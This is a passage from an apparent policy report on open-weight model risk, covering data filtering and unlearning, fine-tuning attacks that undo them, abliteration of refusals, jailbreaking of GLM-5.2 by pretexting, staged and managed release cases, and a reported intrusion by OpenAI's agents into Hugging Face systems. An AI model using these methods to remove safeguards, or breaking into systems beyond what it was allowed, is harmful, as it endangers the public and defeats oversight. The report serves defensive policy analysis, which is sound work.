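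Research that Tse and colleagues cite found that unlearning tends to hide dangerous knowledge without removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could break leading methods.

These findings date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer evidence is not much more encouraging. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When outsiders attacked the same kinds of defence, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps. A step is one update of the weights and usually covers several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would cover 4,800 examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. But several hundred steps is still very little work for anyone who can fine-tune a model. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses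 are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported continuing weaknesses in defences of this type.

A developer who wants to rely on one of these methods should have outsiders attack it in several different ways, and should measure how much the method reduces the model's general ability. Until a method withstands these attacks, it is safer to assume that a skilled team can undo it.

### Filtering the training data

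A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning. O'Brien and colleagues, a team from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and AISI, tested this in biology by training several models from scratch. Their filter had three steps:

1. A language model drew up a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons.
2. A program searched every training document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training set, as about 92% did.
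3. A small classifier read the flagged documents and judged which ones really concerned the unwanted subjects and which only used words such as "pathogen".

The word search takes little computation and leaves only a small share of the documents for the slower classifier to process. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 chips.

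The team compared two versions of the filter. The strict version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents and 9.4% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. The milder version treated the main documents the same way but used the classifier on the final set, and removed only 5.0% of that set. The classifier had cleared almost half of the flagged documents there, so a word list alone evidently throws away a lot of harmless science.

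Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The team tested the models' knowledge with public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

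The team found no loss of ability outside biology when they tested general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but they warn that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

### How much further training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens. The text came from the same documents as the list of suspicious terms, which made this a hard test because the training targeted what the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best existing methods.

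One of those methods was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It worked about as well as filtering before anyone altered the models. But when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models had no more knowledge of the dangerous subjects than before. This is a practical advantage of filtering, since people often weaken safeguards by accident.

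Requiring 10,000 steps is a weaker barrier against a serious attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount, and that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, notes that such an attack may cost only tens of dollars.

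The team is more hopeful that attackers will struggle to find good training material. The research dataset and test questions it used reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This is a real obstacle for a lone attacker, but it protects the public less than the figure suggests, because others could download what one well-funded team produced. It is still uncertain how hard the material is to assemble and how well it would then work.

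The result also may not hold for a large commercial model. The models in the study were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team measured knowledge only with test questions, and as with every tampering test, a better attack might have succeeded.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A model trained on filtered data lacks dangerous knowledge, but it can still use such knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself.

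Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's ability to use dangerous text, even when that text contained the answer. Models with both protections also resisted some other attacks better than models with only one. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the filtered information by searching could read it without the model's help. This limits the added risk of giving a filtered model a search tool, though perhaps not by much if the person cannot understand what they find. The model's ignorance may also limit the risk. Human experts are better than novices at searching for answers in their own field, and a model that knows no virology may likewise be worse at finding and judging sources on it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk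 Management*, nobody had tested this directly in large models, so it is unclear how much protection remains once a filtered model can search.

The team also tried teaching the models false information. They had another AI model rewrite the documents that had supplied the list of suspicious terms, adding errors, and mixed the result into the final stage of training. The false documents worked no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the real questions. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models more familiar with the subject and better at guessing.

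### Where filtering has worked less well

Filtering training data seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When two other teams filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise that removing examples does not stop a model from being rude or obeying harmful requests because neither requires precise knowledge. The model may even need to recognise such behaviour to avoid it. Detailed scientific knowledge, they suggest, comes from a small number of documents, so a model that has not been trained on them has little of the information it would need. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

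It also means that some guidance is too general. Tse and colleagues write that models trained on filtered data resist adversarial fine-tuning far more strongly than models patched afterwards. One of the studies they cite for this filtered out toxic and harmful text, but when O'Brien and colleagues attacked models from that study, the filtered ones did not consistently resist better than the unfiltered ones. A developer can expect durable protection only from filtering out specific technical knowledge.

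Results vary even when developers filter technical knowledge out of training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that one form of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filtering out very narrow scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards either. The reasons are hard to determine because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

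Larger models may be harder to protect. They learn more from fewer examples, so a handful of documents that a filter misses might be enough to teach them dangerous material, and they may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. A filter also has to recognise dangerous material in many languages, and in images as well as text. If the filter fails, the developer may not find out until the end of a long and expensive training run, and may then have to start again. Developers therefore need to plan filtering before training begins, long before they decide about publishing.

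### Models released with weaker hacking skills

In late 2026, several Chinese developers reduced their models' ability to attack computer systems. Moonshot AI gave the most detail when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October. During development, the company found that texts and tasks about software flaws had got into two later stages of training: mid-training, which follows the main training on general text, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material and kept general coding, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

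On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had independently verified the results. If they are right, the model with the measures still succeeds about 90% as often as the one without them. It also scored higher than its predecessor, Kimi K3, so someone who switched to it would get a better hacking tool.

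Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a weak limit, because closed models set that frontier and their operators can watch for abuse. An open model could be well below that frontier and still be the most dangerous hacking tool that anyone can download.

The change may also be easy to reverse. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the models' sizes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it probably kept what Kimi K3 learned about hacking in its main training, and Moonshot reduced its practice at hacking more than its knowledge of it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start, so their durability results do not apply to K3.1 Pro. Comparing two scores cannot show how quickly further training would restore the skill.

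Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. The company said it had limited the cybersecurity data in training to "defensive" content, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. It filtered out material on developing exploits, reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) and penetration testing (breaking into a system to find its weaknesses). In a statement, Tencent acknowledged the potential risks of advanced cyber and biological capabilities and committed to a more responsible approach to training and release.

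Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba also have weaker offensive skills and better defensive ones. Alibaba even kept the full model's weights private for the latest version of its flagship Qwen series. This protects against tampering better than any filter, but gives up the benefits of open weights.

These companies may have had motives besides safety. In October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The proposal is still a draft, but it gives Chinese developers a reason to present their models as weak at hacking. Outside tests of the reduced models would therefore be especially valuable.

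Fangcun AI's founder, Li Xiaojian, thinks removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). He is probably right about the cost, because a developer can remove the material without redesigning the model. The only figures so far, from Moonshot, suggest a modest effect.

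### Separating dangerous skills from useful ones

All of these methods assume that a developer can remove a dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model intact. There is a reasonable case for this in biology. Making a biological weapon takes specific knowledge that a model does not need to write code, translate text or summarise a contract, and *Deep Ignorance* found that models could lose related knowledge without getting worse at unrelated tasks.

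Biologists are the most likely to lose out from filtering, because vaccine research draws on much of the same virology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for closed models, in which only trusted users can connect a filtered model to a database of the missing material. Open-weight developers cannot restrict this connection, because users can give a downloaded model any material they have. They could, however, publish the filtered model and offer a fuller version only to vetted laboratories, through a hosted service.

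The main argument against separation in biology is that nobody knows whether it will keep working as models improve. A model that reasons well enough might work out what the filter removed by drawing on textbooks that no developer would want to exclude. The disappointing result with gpt-oss is also a reason for caution, although a poor filter may have caused it. On present evidence, filtering is worth doing for a model likely to be strong in biology, provided the developer still tests the model by trying to train the knowledge back in.

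Harmful and useful knowledge are harder to separate in cybersecurity, because defenders have to find a system's flaws before fixing them and often have to show that an attack would work. Two of the subjects that Tencent excluded, reverse engineering and penetration testing, are routine work for defenders. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that may be too closely related for data filtering to separate.

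Hacking also depends heavily on general skill. Most of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's cyber tests came from general weaknesses that any developer of a coding agent will try to fix. As models get better at long programming tasks, they will probably get better at hacking too, even if their training data includes nothing about hacking. Moonshot's 81% fits this explanation, although the model may also have learned a good deal about hacking before the company began removing material.

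However, the 9.5-point drop shows that specialised training adds something and that a developer can leave it out. If independent tests confirmed the reports that the reduced models have better defensive skills, that would be stronger evidence that defensive and offensive skills can be separated. Even then, an attacker could use a model that is good at finding flaws and carry out the rest of the attack with other tools. A shortage of training material might slow down an attacker in biology, but it is less of an obstacle in cybersecurity, because practice puzzles are widely available and a computer can check the solutions.

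A more ambitious idea is to train dangerous abilities into a separate part of the model and leave that part out of the published files. Developers could still use the complete model in their own service. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated this only at small scale.

For now, a developer whose model is too good at hacking cannot count on removing that skill before publishing the weights. It can keep the weights private, as Alibaba did, or give defenders time to prepare, as Z.AI did when it warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

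## Staged release and managed access compared with open weights

A developer can let other people use a model without immediately publishing its weights. It can run the model as a service, admit only vetted users, or widen access in steps and publish the weights last. These options let the developer keep some of the control it would lose by publishing, but they exclude people who would benefit.

### Solaiman's scale

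Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the ways developers had released models between 2018 and 2022 into six levels:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the model, and outsiders may not even know it exists.
2. Gradual or staged: the developer releases the model in steps over a set period.
3. Hosted: people use the model on the developer's servers through a simple interface, usually by typing a prompt and reading the answer.
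4. Cloud or API: people connect their own programs to the model through an application programming interface (API), which may also let them fine-tune it.
5. Downloadable: people get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: the developer publishes everything, including data and code.

Models released at levels further down the list are easier for outsiders to audit and harder for developers to control. Developers can also restrict hosted, API and downloadable models to approved people. Managed access covers the hosted and API levels, and most open-weight models are at the "downloadable" level.

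Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other levels describe who can use a model at a given moment. Solaiman classifies models by their original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. A developer planning a staged release still has to choose one of the other levels for each step.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

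OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible passages of English. The company worried that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published the smallest version first.

| Date | Parameters of the version OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
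| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

Between steps, OpenAI and outside partners studied the versions it had built. In a survey by Cornell researchers, people rated the credibility of text from the 355-million-parameter version at 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The last step made the text only slightly more convincing. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it published the full model.

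The survey directly measured what the next stage of the release would add. The lack of observed misuse was weaker evidence, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used copies they ran themselves, and the output of early versions was too poor to attract much abuse.

Releasing smaller versions first would also work less well today. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widens as models grow, so a lack of problems with a small version is weak evidence that a larger one is safe. Most developers now stage access to a single model instead.

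### GLM-5.3: partners first, then the weights

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The company had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and its hacking skill grew faster than expected.

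Baptista and Chen, covering the launch for Reuters, reported scores from Z.AI that nobody had independently verified. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly above the 83.8% Z.AI gave for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

The release had three parts:

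- Selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, and Z.AI planned to widen this group over time.
- Customers could use the model through Z.AI's coding products and API. The company reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users in a "trusted access" programme.
- Z.AI published the weights on 25 August, eleven days after the announcement and three days ahead of schedule, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

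Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.AI, so Wagner is not a detached observer, but the delay set a public precedent.

Publishing the weights ended most of Z.AI's control over the model. Z.AI had added systems that screened requests and monitored the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, but only the refusal training comes with a download. The "trusted access" programme could still restrict Z.AI's own service, but anyone with suitable hardware could now try to get the same functions from the weights. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the weights.

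The delay also did not cover every version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the full model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze. A developer that delays a model over a dangerous skill should test smaller versions for that skill before publishing them.

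### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Under managed access, the developer does not release the weights. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to the model through Project Glasswing so they could prepare their defences. Thinking Machines compares this with responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher privately tells a software maker about a flaw and allows time for a fix.

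Anthropic has since offered one model as two products. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations.

OpenAI similarly divided access to GPT-6 Astra, which it began rolling out on 3 September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and it plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

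A developer cannot divide published weights this way, because a vetted hospital and a criminal download the same files.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) recommends that developers offering managed access to a frontier model first try it in limited environments, then check users' identity or eligibility, cap how much they can use it, filter content and watch for abuse. Developers should also decide in advance when they would restrict the model to fewer uses, suspend it for repairs or retire it. Outside evaluators should get enough access, computing power and time to test the model before deployment.

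Managed access lets a developer respond to misuse that its safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it found to improve its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The case shows that oversight can work, but it doesn't show how often misuse goes unnoticed.

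Nobody can oversee a downloaded model the way a company oversees one it hosts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes hackers on online forums discussing how to get past GLM-5.2's limits. Some got the model to explain how to bypass its limits, and others claimed to be protecting their company from attack. OpenAI would probably detect and ban someone doing this on ChatGPT, but a banned GLM-5.2 user could still run a private copy.

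The same control can cut off legitimate users. The US export order of June 2026, for example, left every customer without Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 within days, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that such restrictions make open-weight models more attractive.

### Hosted fine-tuning and the Thinking Machines sequence

A developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, which gives users more access than an ordinary service but less than a download. Users train the model on their own data, but the weights stay on the provider's servers. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind called Tinker. It also lets users write their own training loops and choose the loss function, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

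The company proposes widening access roughly as follows:

1. A limited group of defenders uses the model through a monitored API to find weaknesses and fix systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build protective tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
3. Vetted safety researchers get "white-box" access, meaning they can examine the model's internals.
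4. The public gets monitored access, which shows what people try to do with the model before its controls come off.
5. Anyone can download the weights.

The order is not fixed. Thinking Machines says a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports and may stop before the last step.

Hosted fine-tuning offers many of the benefits of open weights and lets the provider monitor users, keep its guardrails and revoke access. It is also riskier than an ordinary API because users can train the model towards harmful behaviour. Thinking Machines places the risk between those of an ordinary API and open weights. This is plausible, but the company has a commercial interest in hosted fine-tuning.

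Fine-tuning on a server also gives the developer evidence about the risk of releasing the weights. If customers can restore a dangerous skill with a small amount of data, people who download the weights could do the same. A failure to restore it is less informative, because the provider may block training methods that would work on a private copy.

Thinking Machines acknowledges that the proposal does not yet settle what evidence should justify each step, how to handle uncertainty, what should stop progress, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

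### LLaMA and the limits of a gated download

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. The company offered the weights to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, someone posted a public download link for the weights on the message board 4chan.

Meta kept approving researchers and asked some websites to remove copies, but the files continued to spread. By mid-March, Stanford researchers had used the smallest model to build Alpaca, an early low-cost chatbot. Their legitimate research showed how quickly others could build on the weights, and people without Meta's approval could now do similar work. In July, Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, to anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses.

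Solaiman had described this weakness in a paper that appeared the same month as LLaMA. Researchers share files within their professional circles, and a developer cannot fully monitor whether an approved user passes the weights on. She still thinks gating has some value because it makes sharing harder.

A gated download protects the weights less as the number of approved recipients grows. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with ten recipients, 63% with 100, and more than 99% with 500. A gated download can therefore suit a few secure laboratories, but a developer that approves hundreds of recipients should expect the weights to become public.

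A leak can also end a staged release early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. A leak gives the public the model before the developer has finished testing and documenting it, so a staged release depends on the security of the developer's servers and of every partner that holds the weights.

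### The options compared

| Option | Can the developer withdraw access? | Can it see misuse? | Can it enforce safeguards? | What can outside researchers do? | Who is shut out? | What happens after the weights leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes, if it monitors its own staff and AI agents | Yes | Only what the developer invites them to do | Everyone else | Others get a model that the developer may never have prepared for release |
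| Managed access | Yes | Often, but not what users do elsewhere with the answers | Yes, though some users get around them | Question the model and test its safeguards | People the developer or a government excludes; users who cannot send out their data | The service continues, but people can avoid it |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes | Often, including the training data | Partly; training may weaken refusals, but outside filters remain | Also train the model and study the effects | The same groups | People can train the model without the provider's limits |
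| Staged release | Until it publishes the weights | Until then | Until then | More at each step | Fewer people at each step | The remaining steps lose most of their purpose |
| Gated download | Only through the agreement, not technically | Only through reports from recipients | Only through the agreement | Almost anything the weights make possible | Rejected applicants; people without suitable hardware | The release becomes open in practice |
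| Open weights | No | Only through outside reports | No | Almost anything the weights make possible | People who cannot afford to run the model, unless someone hosts it | The weights are already public |

Even under managed access, researchers can sometimes learn more than a developer publishes. Solaiman notes that people used a testing tool from EleutherAI to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the company's API. But researchers who want to trace how a model produces an answer usually need access to its internals.

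Open-weight models can also be too expensive for many people to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making a model available and making it accessible. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision would take 12 specialised chips costing about $300,000, excluding servers. With a hosted model, a user could pay a few dollars per million tokens. A small clinic may therefore find a closed service easier to use than an open model.

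An ordinary criminal may not be able to run the largest models at home, but can rent computing power or use a smaller model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy-to-use interface also helps people without technical skills use a model for good or harmful purposes, whether or not its weights are open.

### What the waiting time can reveal

Staging a release is worthwhile only if the developer or defenders use the delay. Solaiman observes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI had nine months with GPT-2, which gave partners time to design studies and compare several versions. Z.AI had eleven days with GLM-5.3, enough to run tests and fix some obvious problems, but probably not to learn how people would misuse the model over time.

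User behaviour during a monitored stage can also be misleading. Someone planning a serious attack has good reason to avoid a service that records requests, especially if the developer has announced when the weights will be available. Two weeks with little recorded misuse may mean only that the most dangerous users are waiting for the weights. Adversarial fine-tuning tests avoid this problem because the testers act as the attackers.

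Monitored access is better at revealing misuse the developer did not expect. Customers bring tasks that no tester thought of, and some get around safeguards without meaning to. The developer can study these cases and update its tests before publishing the weights. It should base the delay on how long this work will take, because announcing a fixed date creates pressure to publish even if the work is unfinished.

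### Whether defenders use the time

The case for giving defenders early access is stronger, particularly in cybersecurity, because they can fix a flaw before attackers have a model that finds it. AISI makes a similar argument about the months-long lag between closed and open models.

GLM-5.3 shows how much work defenders may face. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.AI's project had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. At the time of the announcement, the company had publicly disclosed only 53 and was withholding the rest while it notified the projects.

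Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. Maintainers would have had to deal with more than 200 flaws a day to clear the remaining 2,383 in eleven days. Some may have started fixing flaws before the announcement, and many flaws were probably minor. Even so, they probably did not finish before the weights came out, and people could then use the same model to look for the unfixed flaws.

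Users also have to install a fix before it protects them. The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI's researchers built with GLM-5.3 relied on the gap between a fix being written and users installing it. A longer delay would have let more fixes reach users, though it could not have protected computers that nobody updates.

Besides waiting, Z.AI offered to scan open-source projects and give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. This matters because volunteers maintain many widely used programs and may not qualify for a scheme built around large companies. Z.AI argued that smaller teams should not have to depend on a few closed providers for advanced defensive tools. A closed developer can meet the same need by admitting more maintainers to its vetted programme.

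### Whether a rival's release makes waiting pointless

While a developer delays releasing a model, another group may publish an equivalent one. In August 2019, two researchers at Brown University published their own version of the largest GPT-2 model, three months before OpenAI released the original. After that, OpenAI's delay could do little to stop a determined person from using a model of that size.

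Delaying a model's release helps defenders until an equally capable model appears. If a developer holds back a model for 90 days but a rival publishes one with the same dangerous skill on day 30, defenders gain only 30 days. If the rival's model is much weaker or needs far more expensive hardware, waiting longer may still protect people.

A developer therefore needs to compare models on specific skills. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.AI's model scored 84.5% at finding flaws, barely ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 83.3%. DeepSeek had released that version the day before Z.AI's announcement, so delaying GLM-5.3 could do little to keep this skill from attackers.

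The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn flaws into attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%. Judging by these scores, no model published in the meantime closed that gap, so the delay may have kept a better attack tool from the public for eleven days. The developer reported these figures itself, and benchmarks may miss differences that matter in practice.

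A company that delays a release can also lose customers to one that does not, and it bears that loss alone even though everyone benefits from the delay. If developers agreed on a minimum period for warning defenders before release, each would lose less by waiting. But developers outside the agreement could still publish first, and the agreement would need to exempt models that add nothing to what people can already download.

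### The dispute of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter urging American policymakers to support open-weight models. Fortune (2026) lists Meta and Palantir among the signatories. CBS News counted more than 70 companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported that the number had grown to 235 by 2 August and that OpenAI had since signed.

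The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but opposed prohibiting them. In the text posted by Microsoft, they argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and weakens competition. They also argued that open models let many people find weaknesses, develop safeguards and improve the models over time, much as they can inspect and repair open-source software. They added that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

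Willison reads the letter as an attempt to stop the US government from banning or limiting open weights after its intervention against Claude Fable 5. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asks whether the companies were sincere. Many have a commercial interest in open weights, such as Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models, and Microsoft, which rents out computing power. But Anthropic sells access to closed models and would benefit from less competition. These interests don't determine whether either side's arguments are right.

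Anthropic did not sign the letter. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the letter's claim that openness helps people build safeguards. He thought the reverse was at least as likely, CBS News reports.

Research on refusals supports both positions. Thinking Machines points out that researchers discovered how shallow refusals are by studying open weights. They found, for example, that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. Developers need to know this to build stronger safeguards. But the same discovery led to "abliteration", a simple way of removing refusals, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated".

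The comparison with open-source software is also limited. Maintainers can usually fix a bug in a program and release an update, but nobody has a comparable fix for a model whose refusals users can deliberately remove. Having more people study the model may lead to better safeguards for the next one, but the published model stays vulnerable.

Researchers can study many weaknesses in older or smaller open models, and a developer can give a few researchers supervised access to a more capable model without publishing its weights. Open research is therefore a good reason to keep publishing some models, but a weaker reason to publish every frontier model immediately.

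### Hugging Face's investigation

An incident from the same month illustrates the companies' point about defenders. Hugging Face tried to use closed models to analyse an attack in which OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this required submitting large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

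Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers. According to SC Media, the attackers had taken more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face said its AI-assisted approach finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it.

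The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the company's complaint that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" while the guardrails blocked its own work. This is a serious problem for managed access because a safeguard that stops both criminals and the people responding to an attack can make the damage worse, especially when responders have only hours to act.

But the example supports open weights less strongly than it first appears. GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it did not refuse to handle attack material, and CAISI found that its safeguards also allow help with developing exploits. Criminals benefit from these looser limits too. A provider could solve much of the refusal problem by vetting incident responders in advance and giving them a less restricted version, but they would still have to send sensitive data to the provider. A gated download would avoid this, but would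 bring back the risk of the weights leaking.

The model in this case also trailed the closed frontier by several months. The case therefore shows that a capable open model can help defenders, but not that they need the newest one as soon as it is released. OpenAI's position reflects this difference. It signed the letter, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

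*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such alarm may be excessive. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of break-in, on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. This is good evidence that Kimi K3 was far behind those models as an attack tool, but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which came out a month later and scored much higher on the same benchmark in Z.AI's own tests.

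## Rules for deciding whether to publish

Once a developer has test results and knows which safeguards will survive a download, it has to decide whether to publish the weights. Partnership on AI's guidance bases this decision on the type of model and the type of release. Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models by the risk that remains after safeguards, and DeepSeek sorts them by how they compare with other companies' models. Meta tests whether a model could contribute to particular catastrophes. These rules can lead to different decisions about the same model.

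### Partnership on AI's matrix

Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance lists practices for each combination of model capability and release type. It sorts models into three classes by capability: specialised models built for a narrow task, advanced models such as most chatbots and image generators, and frontier models, which are significantly more capable than the best existing models. Release types range from closed development to open access.

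Partnership on AI advises developers of frontier models to start with staged or restricted access and to consider open access once they are confident they can manage the risks. Developers of a small model that only transcribes speech can publish it from the start if they follow the listed practices.

A developer can use the matrix while still planning a model, because it requires no test scores. But the result depends heavily on which class the developer picks, and a model that is ordinary overall but unusually good at one dangerous task could be put in the middle class. The matrix also sets no level of risk at which the developer must keep the weights private.

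### Green, yellow and red zones

In their framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues put each model into one of three zones, each with its own permitted forms of release.

- Green: the developer may publish the weights in full. The remaining risk has to be broadly acceptable both for the original model and for versions others might make of it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take measures against it. The developer can choose a staged release, access for vetted researchers and auditors, a gated download for particular uses, or a hosted service while it evaluates whether to publish.
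- Red: the model has crossed a red line. The developer suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again.

The red lines come from a companion document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Lab. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The framework also sets "yellow lines", which are early warning signs that a developer should strengthen its safety measures.

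Open weights make the biggest difference in the yellow zone. The usual measures there are identity checks, filters and monitoring, which developers cannot enforce once people download the weights. In practice, developers therefore do not yet release a yellow model's weights to everyone.

A model rated yellow can still be released openly later, and Tse and colleagues cite the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. They recommend reducing the risk and reassessing it until it is acceptable. They also recommend repeating the affected tests when the form of release changes, so approving a model for a hosted service does not approve it for download. Moving a model from yellow to green may be difficult, because the most durable safeguards have to be added during training. The developer might have to retrain the model, or wait until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

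If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can no longer suspend anything. It has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders to limit the harm.

The choice of zone, like the framework's danger thresholds, is a matter of judgement. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the added risk of a release against its added benefit, and accept that the answer depends on how much risk each developer tolerates. An outsider therefore cannot work out the zone from a model's test results alone.

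### DeepSeek's three levels

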